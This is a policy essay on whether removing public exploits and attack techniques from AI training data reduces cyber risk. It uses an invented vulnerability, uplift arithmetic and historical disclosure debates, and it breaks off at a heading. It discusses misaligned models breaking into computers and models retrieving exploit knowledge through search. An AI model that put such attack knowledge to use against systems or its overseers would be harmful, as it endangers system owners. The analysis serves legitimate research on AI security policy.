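# Public Exploits and the Value of Filtering Them from AI Training Data

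## Public exploits, training filters and the counterfactual question

An exploit is code, or a written procedure, that uses a flaw in software to gain access to a computer or control over it. Security researchers publish thousands of exploits, and tutorials on writing them, because defenders want to test their own systems and understand how attacks work. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and program code, learn from enormous collections of web pages and code that contain a good deal of this material. One proposal is to remove it before training, but an attacker can still find it with a search engine. How much a filter would achieve therefore depends on the counterfactual question of what the attacker could have done if the model had never learned the material.

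### One vulnerability from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner did not allow. The coordination centre CERT/CC describes the usual phases of a vulnerability's life, from private discovery to the installation of a fix, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. More people learn about the flaw as it moves through these phases. This section uses the example of ParcelGate, an invented file-transfer server that a few thousand companies run on machines connected to the internet. Its flaw is numbered CVE-1900-2041. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) reserve the prefix "CVE-1900-" for examples, so no real flaw has that number.

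On day 0 an outside researcher notices that ParcelGate mishandles very long file names. About 7,200 external people and teams were credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Large software companies pay them for valid reports through programs called bug bounties. For now, only the researcher who found it knows about the ParcelGate flaw, unless someone else has found it independently, which CERT/CC's guide treats as always possible. The flaw is now a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, or one that attackers exploit before it is disclosed.

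On day 3 she reports it to the company that makes ParcelGate. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) distinguishes direct disclosure, where the finder and vendor negotiate in private and may tell nobody else, from full disclosure, where the finder publishes immediately and may not even warn the vendor. She chooses coordinated disclosure, the common practice today, in which the vendor gets a fixed period to prepare a patch before anyone publishes. Only she, the vendor's security staff and perhaps a coordinator now have the information.

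The vendor also reserves a CVE identifier. A CVE is the public identifier and short description of a disclosed vulnerability, but the number can exist before the description does: *CVEs and the NVD Process*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that an identifier still awaiting its details carries the tag RESERVED. The average wait between reservation and publication was about 33 days in 2024, down from more than 400 in 2013, according to *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026). (CVSS is the industry's standard severity rating.)

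On day 40 the vendor releases a patch and, a few hours later, an advisory telling customers to install it. This is the usual order. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix came before public disclosure in about 86% of the cases it examined and after it in about 6%. Everyone can now learn that the flaw exists, and a skilled reader can work out roughly where it was by comparing the old code with the new.

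The CVE record follows on day 41. The CVE Program's rules require it to name an affected product, give the type of flaw, describe the flaw in prose and link to at least one public reference. They do not require attack code, and few people could attack a ParcelGate server with the record alone. CVE-1900-2041 is now an n-day, a vulnerability that is publicly disclosed but still unpatched on some systems. Some papers call this a "one-day".

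On day 43 a second researcher, who has studied the patch, posts a proof of concept. This code triggers the vulnerability, often only by crashing the program, but is not yet a working attack. A working exploit, which gives its user control of the server, appears on a code-sharing site on day 60. Turning a proof of concept into a working exploit can take a lot of work. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces an older CVSS scale on which proof-of-concept code "may require substantial modification by a skilled attacker", while functional code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. The current version of the scale no longer makes this distinction, and its top rating requires only that either attacks have been reported or a toolkit exists. So knowing that a public exploit exists is not enough to tell how much work remains for the person who downloads it.

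On day 75 somebody contributes a Metasploit module, which removes much of that work and makes the information available to people who could not have written the exploit themselves. Metasploit is a free framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find the weak points. The *Glossary* from Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, defines a module as standalone code that extends the framework; an exploit module is a packaged, configurable exploit for a particular vulnerability. Rapid7 releases new modules weekly, according to its *Getting Started with Metasploit*. *The Modules Page*, also from Rapid7, describes a search by CVE number and a reliability ranking that runs from exploits that never crash their target to ones that hardly work.

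Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, found public exploits for 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years, about 4%. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, found published proof-of-concept code for 2,212 of 25,159 vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2018, and packaged exploits, in Metasploit or two similar frameworks, for only 283.

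ParcelGate's history is also simpler than most. Attackers may have a private exploit before the vendor learns of the flaw, and the date someone publishes an exploit is different from the date someone first uses one. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) distinguishes these dates because one of its data feeds had recorded exploit publications as attacks, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in the paper's first measurement.

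Each company then has to install the patch, which is slow. Jacobs and colleagues cite data from almost 300 companies, where the median time to fix a vulnerability was 100 days and three quarters were fixed within 392 days. Those figures date from 2019, and practice may have changed since. At that pace, though, a sizeable share of ParcelGate servers would still be vulnerable when the module came out, and some would be vulnerable a year later. By this stage anyone can find out how to attack ParcelGate, but as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out, the date a given company patched is known only inside that company. Mosk likewise cautions that a vendor's fix does not show whether users installed it.

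### Filters and retrieval

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a large body of text. A pretraining filter removes chosen documents from that text beforehand. Typically, a program first checks every document against a list of keywords, which takes little compute, and keeps those with few or no matches. It sends the rest to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which estimates how likely each document is to be unwanted. The program then deletes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more unwanted material but also more harmless documents. Two groups have filtered subjects other than exploits. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology texts, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic, used a classifier to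 remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In retrieval, a model fetches outside documents into its working text while it does a task. A model with a search tool can look up CVE-1900-2041, read the page and use what it finds, even if a filter removed that page from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way.

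### Available to whom?

People who doubt the value of filtering tend to say that public exploits are "available" anyway, which can mean two things. An exploit is available to a person who can get it without the model. This sense, called counterfactual availability, concerns whether an attacker could get the same information if the model had never learned it. An exploit is available to a model that learned it in training or can retrieve it during the task.

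An exploit can be available to people without being available to a model. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing in its training data was published. Suppose a model's cutoff falls on day 30 of the ParcelGate timeline, and an attacker runs it with no search tool. On day 75, anyone with a browser can get the Metasploit module, but the model has no information about CVE-1900-2041 because its training data ended ten days before the vendor said anything in public. If the attacker pastes the module's code into the conversation, the exploit becomes available to the model too.

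The same case shows a limit of filtering. A developer could not have filtered CVE-1900-2041 out of that training data because the data did not contain it. When a flaw is disclosed after the training cutoff, neither a filtered nor an unfiltered model has seen the specific code, so any difference between them must come from what they learned about older flaws and general technique.

A public exploit can also be more available to some people than to others. A proof of concept that crashes ParcelGate is useful to someone who can turn it into a working attack, but someone who cannot read it can download the same file and get almost nothing from it. If a model can explain or finish the code, it may make more difference to the second person than to the first, even though it has supplied nothing secret.

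### Search alone, a filtered model and an unfiltered one

A fair test of a filter compares what the same attacker achieves under three conditions. Suppose a hundred people of equal skill each try to break into an unpatched ParcelGate server in a laboratory. First they have a search engine and existing tools but no language model, and the share who succeed is the search baseline, *S*. Next they have web search and a model whose pretraining data was filtered, and the share who succeed is *F*. Last they have web search and an unfiltered model, and the share who succeed is *U*.

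Uplift is how much better an attacker does with a model than at the search baseline, so for the unfiltered model it is *U* − *S*. What the filter prevents is *U* − *F*. The remaining difference, *F* − *S*, is the help that the attacker still gets from the filtered model:

*U* − *S* = (*U* − *F*) + (*F* − *S*)

A hypothetical example shows why these quantities should be kept separate. Suppose 20% of people succeed with search alone, 35% with the filtered model and 40% with the unfiltered one. The uplift is 20 percentage points, and the filter prevents 5 of them. If only 22% succeed with the filtered model, the uplift is still 20 points, but the filter prevents 18. An experiment that measures only *U* and *S* therefore gives an upper limit on what a filter could prevent, assuming that attackers can ignore a model that does not help them, but it does not show how close the filter comes to that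 limit.

Filtering could therefore be nearly worthless for either of two reasons. The unfiltered model may add little to a search engine, so that *U* is close to *S*. Or it may add a lot, but a filtered model with a search tool may recover nearly all of it, so that *F* is close to *U*. Each reason needs its own evidence, the first from a trial with a good search-only group and the second from testing a filtered model with a search tool.

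The three numbers depend on the attacker's skill as well as the model. An expert might succeed every time under all three conditions, while a beginner might need the model for every step. The numbers also depend on what other models the attacker can get. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model without the developer monitoring its use, so if an equally capable unfiltered one is available, an attacker can use it and avoid the filter altogether.

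A higher success rate also does not by itself establish more harm. The marginal value of filtering is the harm it prevents that would otherwise have occurred, minus the filter's drawbacks. A developer that already trains its model to refuse attack requests and monitors accounts for misuse may stop some of the same attackers without a filter. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer rely on that monitoring, so the same difference between *U* and *F* may be worth more.

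### What a filter could remove

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists unusually concrete candidates for removal, including all CVEs, exploitation techniques and tools such as Metasploit. A filter would affect these kinds of material differently.

Exploit code for one specific vulnerability works only against software that has that vulnerability. The exploit for CVE-1900-2041, for example, works only against ParcelGate. Such code becomes less useful as companies patch. It is fairly easy to find in a training set because people who publish it usually mention the CVE number.

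General exploitation techniques can be reused from one flaw to the next. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker strings together fragments of code already in the target program. Textbooks, university courses and defenders' reports teach such techniques, often alongside ordinary programming. The LessWrong post treats nearly everything on its list as easy to detect, which seems more plausible for CVE numbers than for a chapter on how programs manage memory.

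Packaged tools also differ because an attacker does not need a model to reproduce them. Metasploit remains free to download whatever a developer deletes from a training set. A filter can remove the manuals, tutorials, worked examples and module code from which a model learns to operate the tool. The categories overlap somewhat, since the ParcelGate module is both specific code and part of a packaged tool, but a result about one kind of material should not be treated as a result about all of them.

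There are three main positions on filtering. The first is that filtering public material changes little, since attackers and their models can look it up. The second, taken by the LessWrong post, is that filtering public material is still worthwhile because it makes misuse require more skill, money and time. The third is that only new or unpublished techniques should be filtered, because filtering can't withhold what attackers can already find by searching.

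## The case that filtering public exploits changes little

A critic of filtering can accept that exploits are dangerous and that a filter does exactly what its designers intended. The trouble, on this view, is that deleting a document from a training set leaves it on the web. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The material is public. Anyone can download the Metasploit module for ParcelGate or read a tutorial on the technique it uses.
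2. An attacker who is able to use the material is able to find it.
3. A model with a search tool can find it as well, and an attacker can paste it into the conversation if the model has no such tool.
4. Removing the material from the training data therefore changes no outcome.

Some attackers could not use an exploit even if they had it, so publication alone does not make filtering useless. The argument that filtering changes little is much stronger if it treats skilled and unskilled attackers separately. Skilled attackers can already turn a proof of concept into a working exploit without a model, so filtering hinders them little. Unskilled attackers do need a model's help, but a filtered model can still read the public page when they ask. In the notation used above, *U* is close to *S* for skilled attackers, and *F* is close to *U* for unskilled ones. In both cases *U* − *F*, the part that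 the filter prevents, is small.

Even if many people can find public exploits but can't use them, filtering achieves nothing when a filtered model with a search tool can use the exploits for them. Defenders of filtering need to show that some attackers would fail with a search engine alone, and would also fail with a filtered model that can look up what it wasn't trained on.

The critic can also point to open-weight models. An attacker who has the weights can restore the missing material by fine-tuning (training the model further on texts he chooses). O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered biology models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They suggested that an attacker's main difficulty might be getting good training texts, and noted that the biology dataset they used belonged to a project that cost over $200,000. Metasploit's contributors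 have already collected much of the equivalent material for exploits, so I expect fine-tuning to undo an exploit filter more easily than a biology filter, though we can't tell from the biology experiments how much more easily.

### Locks, pits and software

The idea that attackers already know what defenders are afraid to publish is much older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs caused a public controversy by picking two of England's most respected locks, made by the firms Bramah and Chubb. Some people worried that discussing the weaknesses openly would teach thieves, which Hobbs and Dodd called a fallacy in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). They wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and knew a good deal about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. They made the same point about watered-down milk, arguing that milkmen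 already knew the tricks and that exposing the tricks only taught customers to be careful.

The passage claims that rogues already have the knowledge and that honest people benefit from getting it. Supporters of full disclosure in computer security relied on both claims. They argued that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they have never heard of, and that vendors have more reason to fix a flaw everybody knows about. Opponents replied that fewer people could attack if fewer had the details.

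Only the claim about rogues applies to filtering. Filtering training data removes nothing from the web, so the administrator of a ParcelGate server can still learn about the flaw from the advisory and test her machine with the public module. The drawback for her is that a filtered model may give her less help. Hobbs's argument therefore supports publishing exploits more strongly than it supports keeping them in training data.

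Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when secrecy helps security in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He used the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but if he survives he can tell others where it is, perhaps by posting the location on the internet. Attackers can likewise test the same packaged software again and again and share what worked, so its designer should assume that they know a good deal about it.

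Swire turned this into a more general model in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, the model considers how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

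In Swire's model of disclosure, the location of a base's booby traps belongs in the military cell. The futility argument is that a published exploit belongs in the public-domain cell, because Metasploit already distributes it and one more copy in a training set gives attackers almost nothing. Swire's model can't establish by itself that the extra copy matters so little, because it ranks effects only as "high" or "low", as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* pointed out.

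Swire's article also discusses how search engines enlarge the public domain. A paper in a university library was always public in some sense, but far more people could use it once they could find it from home. Language models may enlarge the public domain again by explaining what people find. If they do, training a model on exploits is a kind of disclosure, and the critic can't assume it adds nothing.

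### The argument in AI policy

Debates about AI took up the same reasoning under the name of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what attackers could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for anyone who claims that open-weight models make some kind of misuse worse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
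2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete, including the cybersecurity study by Seger and colleagues (2023). That study described the creation of malware in very broad terms, identified no clear attackers, and did not compare open models with information on the internet or with closed models. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't establish on its own that open models increase the risk.

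In their own cyber analysis, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws. Attackers already had tools such as Metasploit and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to see what breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same technology. To illustrate this, they showed code with a recently disclosed flaw to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open-weight model. Both detected that the code copied data without checking whether it would fit.

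That verdict depended on three assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them to update their security practices, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. It also covered only finding flaws. Kapoor and colleagues said that malware creation needed a separate analysis, and they did not examine training filters. Their framework is a good reason to demand a comparison with the web, but not to assume that the comparison will show a difference near zero.

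OpenAI published a similar assessment the same month. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (February 2024), based on work with Microsoft, announced that OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and do basic programming. OpenAI added that, in earlier tests with outside security experts, GPT-4 had offered only limited help with malicious cyber tasks beyond what public tools without AI could do.

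Both assessments are now out of date. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level. The 2024 statement is therefore no longer evidence that OpenAI's models add little to public tools. The new ratings suggest that *U* has risen, but they do not measure *F*, because they do not compare each model with a version trained on filtered data. If a filtered Astra with a search tool would be nearly as capable, the critic is still right that filtering changes little, though wrong that the models add little to public tools.

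The critic can draw another argument from a footnote by O'Brien and colleagues, who favour filtering. They wrote that a model is likely to offer limited uplift when an attacker can give it a search tool, because a person could use the tool directly. If that is correct, *F* is close to *S*. If retrieval also gives a filtered model the information it missed in training, then *S*, *F* and *U* are all close together, and a filter can prevent very little.

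The footnote seems right about looking up a fact. It fits the same paper's open-book test, whose questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the relevant abstract. An exploit is different because finding it may be easier than using it. A person and a model can run the same search and download the same file, but perhaps only the model can use it.

### Finding an exploit and using it

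The premise that anyone able to use an exploit can find it is probably true, or close to true. But it covers only people who can already use exploits, and a model might make the most difference to people who can't.

Price, a contemporary of Hobbs, observed in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had published the method for picking both locks nearly twenty years before, but that very few people knew of it. Price wrote that Hobbs had now taught the method to every lock-picker in England, but that each would still need "the requisite tools and fingers".

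Picking a lock took manual skill as well as knowledge of the method. A notice added to Hobbs and Dodd's treatise in 1868 reports the argument of a Mr Smyth, who was defending the Bramah lock. He said that Hobbs had needed sixteen days to pick one that was forty years old and had known defects, and that another man had kept a Bramah cellar-door lock for twelve months, spent his evenings making instruments for it, and failed. Smyth wanted the lock to look secure, so his examples deserve some suspicion, but they illustrate how much work can remain after somebody has published the method.

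The same is true of much public exploit code. Suppose an attacker finds the ParcelGate proof of concept on day 43. He still has to work out which companies run the software and haven't patched it. The code may be written for a different version from the one he is attacking. If his first attempt fails, he has to work out why. The counts by Jacobs and colleagues, described above, suggest that this is the usual situation, since almost eight vulnerabilities had published proof-of-concept code for every one that had a packaged exploit.

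The attacker may also be limited in how often he can try. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security specialist Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's model that an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that he can't if the program is on somebody else's machine and he lacks continuous access to it. An attacker can practise on his own copy of ParcelGate for weeks, but a particular company may notice his first failed attempt and close the hole. In that case, a model that helps him get it right the first time is more useful to him than a link to the code.

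The argument that filtering is futile is strongest for the small share of flaws that have a packaged exploit. Hobbs's manual skill could not be downloaded, but a Metasploit module has much of its author's skill built in, which leaves less for a model to add. The argument is weaker for the larger group of flaws with only rough code.

Even for that larger group, a filter might not help. Much of the work of adapting an exploit is ordinary programming, such as reading error messages and changing code to fit another version. A model learns those skills from millions of harmless documents that no exploit filter would remove. The rest is knowledge of how attacks work, which a broad filter might remove and a search tool might or might not restore. If the programming matters most, filtering would change little even if the critic is wrong about skill. Trials with human attackers, discussed later, can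 measure how much a model helps people of different skill levels.

"Changes no outcome" also leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose a skilled attacker needs two days to adapt an exploit for one company and always succeeds. With an unfiltered model, he needs two hours. His success rate is the same, so *U* equals *S*, but he can attack many more companies in a month. If he would need a full day with a filtered model, the filter prevents a good deal of harm that comparing success rates would not show. The critic has to claim that retrieval restores speed as well as ability, which goes further than the original premises.

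### Compared with what?

So far the comparison has been between a model and a search engine. An attacker also has last year's models, and a developer may well include them in the baseline when it asks how much its new model adds. Each new model can then appear to add little, even as the total help that models give attackers keeps growing.

Suppose 20% of a group of attackers succeed with search alone. A first model raises this to 25%, and each of the next five models adds another 5 percentage points. Every developer can compare its model with the web plus the previous model and truthfully report an increase of 5 points. By the sixth release, half of the attackers succeed, which is more than double the original share, although each release added only a sixth of the increase.

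Developers can apply the same reasoning to each other's models. One may decide that filtering is pointless because attackers could use a rival's unfiltered model instead. If the rival reasons the same way, neither filters, and the exploits remain available partly because both developers assumed they would be.

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk relative to earlier technologies, closed models "or other relevant reference points", and they also allow hypothetical baselines. This flexibility is reasonable because different decisions need different comparisons, but two people can follow the six steps carefully and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they choose different baselines.

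One reply is to fix the baseline at a point before capable models existed. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, did this in April 2025. One of its criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools and no frontier AI. The framework gives the tools available in 2021 as an example baseline. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change.

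With a fixed baseline, the sixth model in the example counts as a 30-point increase, and the developer can't excuse that increase by comparing the model only with its previous release. The mention of scale and cost also covers skilled attackers who would succeed without a model but work faster with one. But "net new" is a test for choosing areas of risk, and it wasn't meant to measure what one training filter prevents.

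The moving baseline is useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for a filter. If attackers can already download an equally capable unfiltered model, filtering one more model today will prevent very little, however large the total increase since 2021 has been. A government deciding whether all developers should filter needs the fixed baseline, because its decision would change which other models are available.

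Public exploits create another problem with a baseline date such as 2021. New exploits appear every week, and people can use them without AI. If a trial in 2026 limited its search-only group to the tools and web pages of 2021, that group would lack the latest Metasploit modules, and some of the benefit attributed to the model would actually come from those modules. A better baseline would keep the web up to date and leave out only the AI. This is getting harder to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and researchers would have to switch those answers off for the search-only group.

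## The case for filtering them although they are public

Shay Ben Moshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research, published *On excluding dangerous information from training* on 17 November 2023. It is a short post, with only five comments in the listing on GreaterWrong (2023), a mirror of the LessWrong forum. Ben Moshe knew that models might one day fetch the missing material from the internet, and he thought a filter was worth having anyway. He proposed removing:

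- specific vulnerabilities and exploits, including all CVEs
- classes of vulnerability, such as heap overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory
- mitigations, the defences that compilers and operating systems apply, such as loading a program at an unpredictable place in memory
- exploitation techniques, such as return-oriented programming
- security tools, such as Metasploit and fuzzers

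He was less sure about technical accounts of real incidents and about the code of particular targets, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic. He thought a small language model could serve as the classifier, and that missing some documents would be acceptable because models need many examples to learn anything in training.

Ben Moshe expected a filter to reduce two kinds of risk. The first is misuse. An attacker would have to train an advanced model himself or obtain the filtered model's weights and fine-tune them, and both take know-how, money and time. The second is misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many of the feared scenarios involve a model breaking into computers, which is harder for a model that never learned how. He did not claim that filtering would eliminate either risk, or that it would do much about superintelligence.

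He also thought filtering would reduce a model's usefulness only slightly, because attack knowledge is narrow and most legitimate users never need it. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an essay from six months earlier, similarly suggested that removing documents on how models work and how researchers detect misaligned ones might bring large safety gains "at almost no general capability cost".

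### Would a filtered model write insecure code?

One commenter objected that a model without cybersecurity knowledge would write insecure code. People would put some of that code online without a security-conscious person reading it, and criminals would take over the machines that ran it. The commenter expected users in a hurry to ignore any warning from the model.

Ben Moshe replied that writing safe code and attacking code take different knowledge. Programmers need to know the common mistakes and how to avoid them, and he agreed that this material should probably stay, at least for models that complete code. But programmers don't need to know return-oriented programming, and their compilers and operating systems apply the mitigations against it for them. They also don't need the last few years of CVEs, which he thought mainly helped people attack unpatched machines.

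The reply is persuasive about techniques and tools, but it narrows the proposal. Ben Moshe's original list included heap overflows, a common mistake that programmers should know about. His point about learning from many examples also weakens his case. If a model learns little from a few leftover exploit pages, it may also learn little from a few pages on secure coding, and it may need thousands of real vulnerabilities to learn what bad code looks like. He raised this possibility himself but thought the effect would be insignificant.

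Models trained without such a filter often write insecure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 programming prompts and found vulnerabilities in 64.8% of the answers on average. Telling the models to follow security best practices lowered this only to 60.8%, and errors in allocating memory hardly changed. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), a vendor's report, puts the share of secure answers at about 56% in summer 2026, against 55% in its first edition. Models became much better at attacking software over that period, which is some evidence that attacking software and writing secure code are separate skills, although the average pools all the models tested. It doesn't show that removing exploits would be harmless, since a filtered model might write even less secure code.

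Separating the two kinds of text may be harder than Ben Moshe thought. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks hazardous training documents instead of deleting them. For biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to protect the model's ordinary knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers also added 4,173 cybersecurity documents, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the dangerous kind and the model would tend to refuse too much without them.

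How much a filter removes also depends on what its designers count as hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, includes a rule for rating cybersecurity texts from 0 to 10. A text counts as offensive only if its instructions are clear and detailed enough for a reader to carry out an attack. Textbooks and even code don't count without that detail. This rule would remove the exploit for ParcelGate but probably keep its CVE record, whereas Ben Moshe's original list would remove both.

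Attack skill seems to need more than general programming. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that extra training on coding sometimes improved models at hacking competitions and sometimes made them considerably worse. Training one model specifically on exploit development raised its score on a test of 16 exploitation steps from 12.96% to 19.05%. The gain was modest, and in the two cases the paper describes, the model still did not reach the most advanced steps.

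Anthropic's models show a similar gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one set of tests, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model for attacks. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap as deliberate and the remaining gains as a by-product of general improvement. The two models may differ in other ways, and leaving out special training is a much smaller step than deleting every public exploit from pretraining. The comparison suggests that a developer can limit exploitation more easily than bug-finding, but it doesn't measure the effect of a filter.

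### Looking it up or working it out

Ben Moshe's argument about misalignment depends on timing. A filtered model could still attack computers if it could learn the missing material from the internet or was clever enough to reinvent it. He expected models to become dangerous for other reasons before they gained either ability. If *D* is the date when models become dangerous for those other reasons, and *L* is the date when they can acquire attack knowledge themselves, filtering gives safety researchers a period of *L* − *D* to work in, or no extra time if *L* comes first.

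For models with web access, *L* has arrived. Models now search, read and run programs over many steps, so they can read a page about an exploit and try what it describes. Even the filtered biology models could use what they were given to read. Whether looking something up is as good as having learned it is a separate question, which needs direct tests.

It is less clear whether models can reinvent exploitation techniques that were filtered from their training data. ITPro reports that Claude Mythos found previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. By June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 far ahead of its earlier Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploit development. These models can clearly do more than reproduce old CVEs. However, finding a new flaw is different from inventing a technique for exploiting it, and nobody outside the developers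 can easily check which techniques were in a model's training data.

*AgentXploit* (2026) tested an automated attacker on public vulnerabilities, but could not establish what its commercial model had been trained on. The paper removed identifiers, comments and file names from the code in one experiment, and counted only attacks that worked on a running system. Even so, it could not rule out that remembered exploit strategies had helped, so we can't tell from its results how a model without those memories would have done.

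Several parts of the original case now fail:

- A filter no longer buys much time against a misaligned model that can search the web.
- An attacker no longer has to train or fine-tune a model to fill the gap, because he can give a filtered model a search tool.
- Ben Moshe expected most developers to have little reason to include attack material. In *MiST* (2026), researchers deliberately built training data for security models from advisories, vulnerable code and catalogues of attack methods.
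- He expected specialists to use narrow models, which would carry less risk of misalignment. Anthropic instead offers one general model in two forms. As CyberScoop reported, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos have the same underlying model, with added safeguards in the public one.

His call for laboratories to filter dangerous information has had more success outside cybersecurity. Chen and colleagues reported that when Anthropic experimented with filtering out weapons information, a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance, while the model kept its useful abilities.

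The remaining case for filtering is more modest. It rests on situations where looking things up takes effort, needs a good starting point or isn't possible, rather than on the assumption that models can never look things up.

### Time and trouble

A filter may deter an attacker by making an attack take longer. Suppose a hundred people would like to break into a ParcelGate server, and the time they are willing to spend is spread evenly between 0 and 50 hours. If the attack takes 30 hours with search alone, 40 of them will finish it. If it takes 10 hours with an unfiltered model, 80 will. If filtering raises the time from 10 hours to 12, because the model has to look things up, it would deter only 4 of those 80. If filtering raises it to 25 hours, it would deter 30.

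The example shows why "it raises the bar" is an incomplete argument. Almost any obstacle deters somebody, so the length of the delay matters, and that depends on how well retrieval works. It also matters who does the reading, because a person who has to read forty web pages may give up, but a model can read them for him while he does something else.

Once one attacker has collected the right pages and written instructions for using them with a filtered model, others can copy both. The delay caused by filtering is therefore most useful against people who work alone on unusual targets, where nobody has collected the pages for them. For a flaw that already has a Metasploit module, the delay may be a few minutes.

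### Pointing to what is already known

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, argued that repeating public information can still do harm. He defined an attention hazard as a risk that arises from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if these are already known. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the best one. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are worth looking into.

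Bostrom was writing about people and publications, but his idea also applies quite well to models. An attacker who knows only that a company exchanges large files with its customers would have to search tens of thousands of published vulnerabilities, and may never have heard of ParcelGate. If a model's output includes a suggestion to check for CVE-1900-2041, he can skip most of that search, even though the vulnerability was already public.

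Retrieval may not fully replace learned knowledge, because a search tool works best for someone who knows what to ask. A model that has never read about return-oriented programming can't search for it by name, though it may find the name in a general article on memory errors. The effect of a filter could therefore be large on the first query but small after a few more.

Critics can answer that public sources already point attackers to useful exploits. Metasploit ranks its exploits, and scoring systems estimate which vulnerabilities attackers are likely to use. A filtered model could look up these rankings and scores. This answer seems right for well-known flaws, so the attention hazard is a stronger reason to filter obscure material than to filter famous exploits.

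Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. A rule that removes every CVE reveals little about which ones are serious, because it removes the trivial ones too. A developer that published a short list of the specific exploits it had removed would help attackers identify the serious ones.

### Joining scattered pieces

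The ParcelGate advisory, patch and proof of concept are all public, and a university website may also have a tutorial on turning that kind of crash into control of a machine. An attacker who found only two of these might get nowhere. A model trained on unfiltered data may have learned from all four kinds of material and be able to combine them into a procedure that no single page contains.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the defence of secure coding. To stop a model from joining separate pieces of information, a filter would have to remove the pieces themselves, many of which are harmless and useful. The WMDP rule keeps a text that does not contain enough detail "by itself", so a filter built on it would catch a complete tutorial but could leave the pieces from which a model can reconstruct the tutorial. Ben Moshe's original list removes more of the pieces, and with them more of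 what a programmer needs. Someone who relies on both arguments has to say which pieces are needed for attacks but not for safe code. Exploitation techniques are the best candidates.

Joining pieces is also a general skill, so a filtered model that finds all four pages with a search tool can read them side by side, perhaps more accurately than an unfiltered model can remember them. The filter then helps only when the model fails to find a piece or doesn't recognise its importance, which is again the problem of knowing where to look.

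### Working without the web

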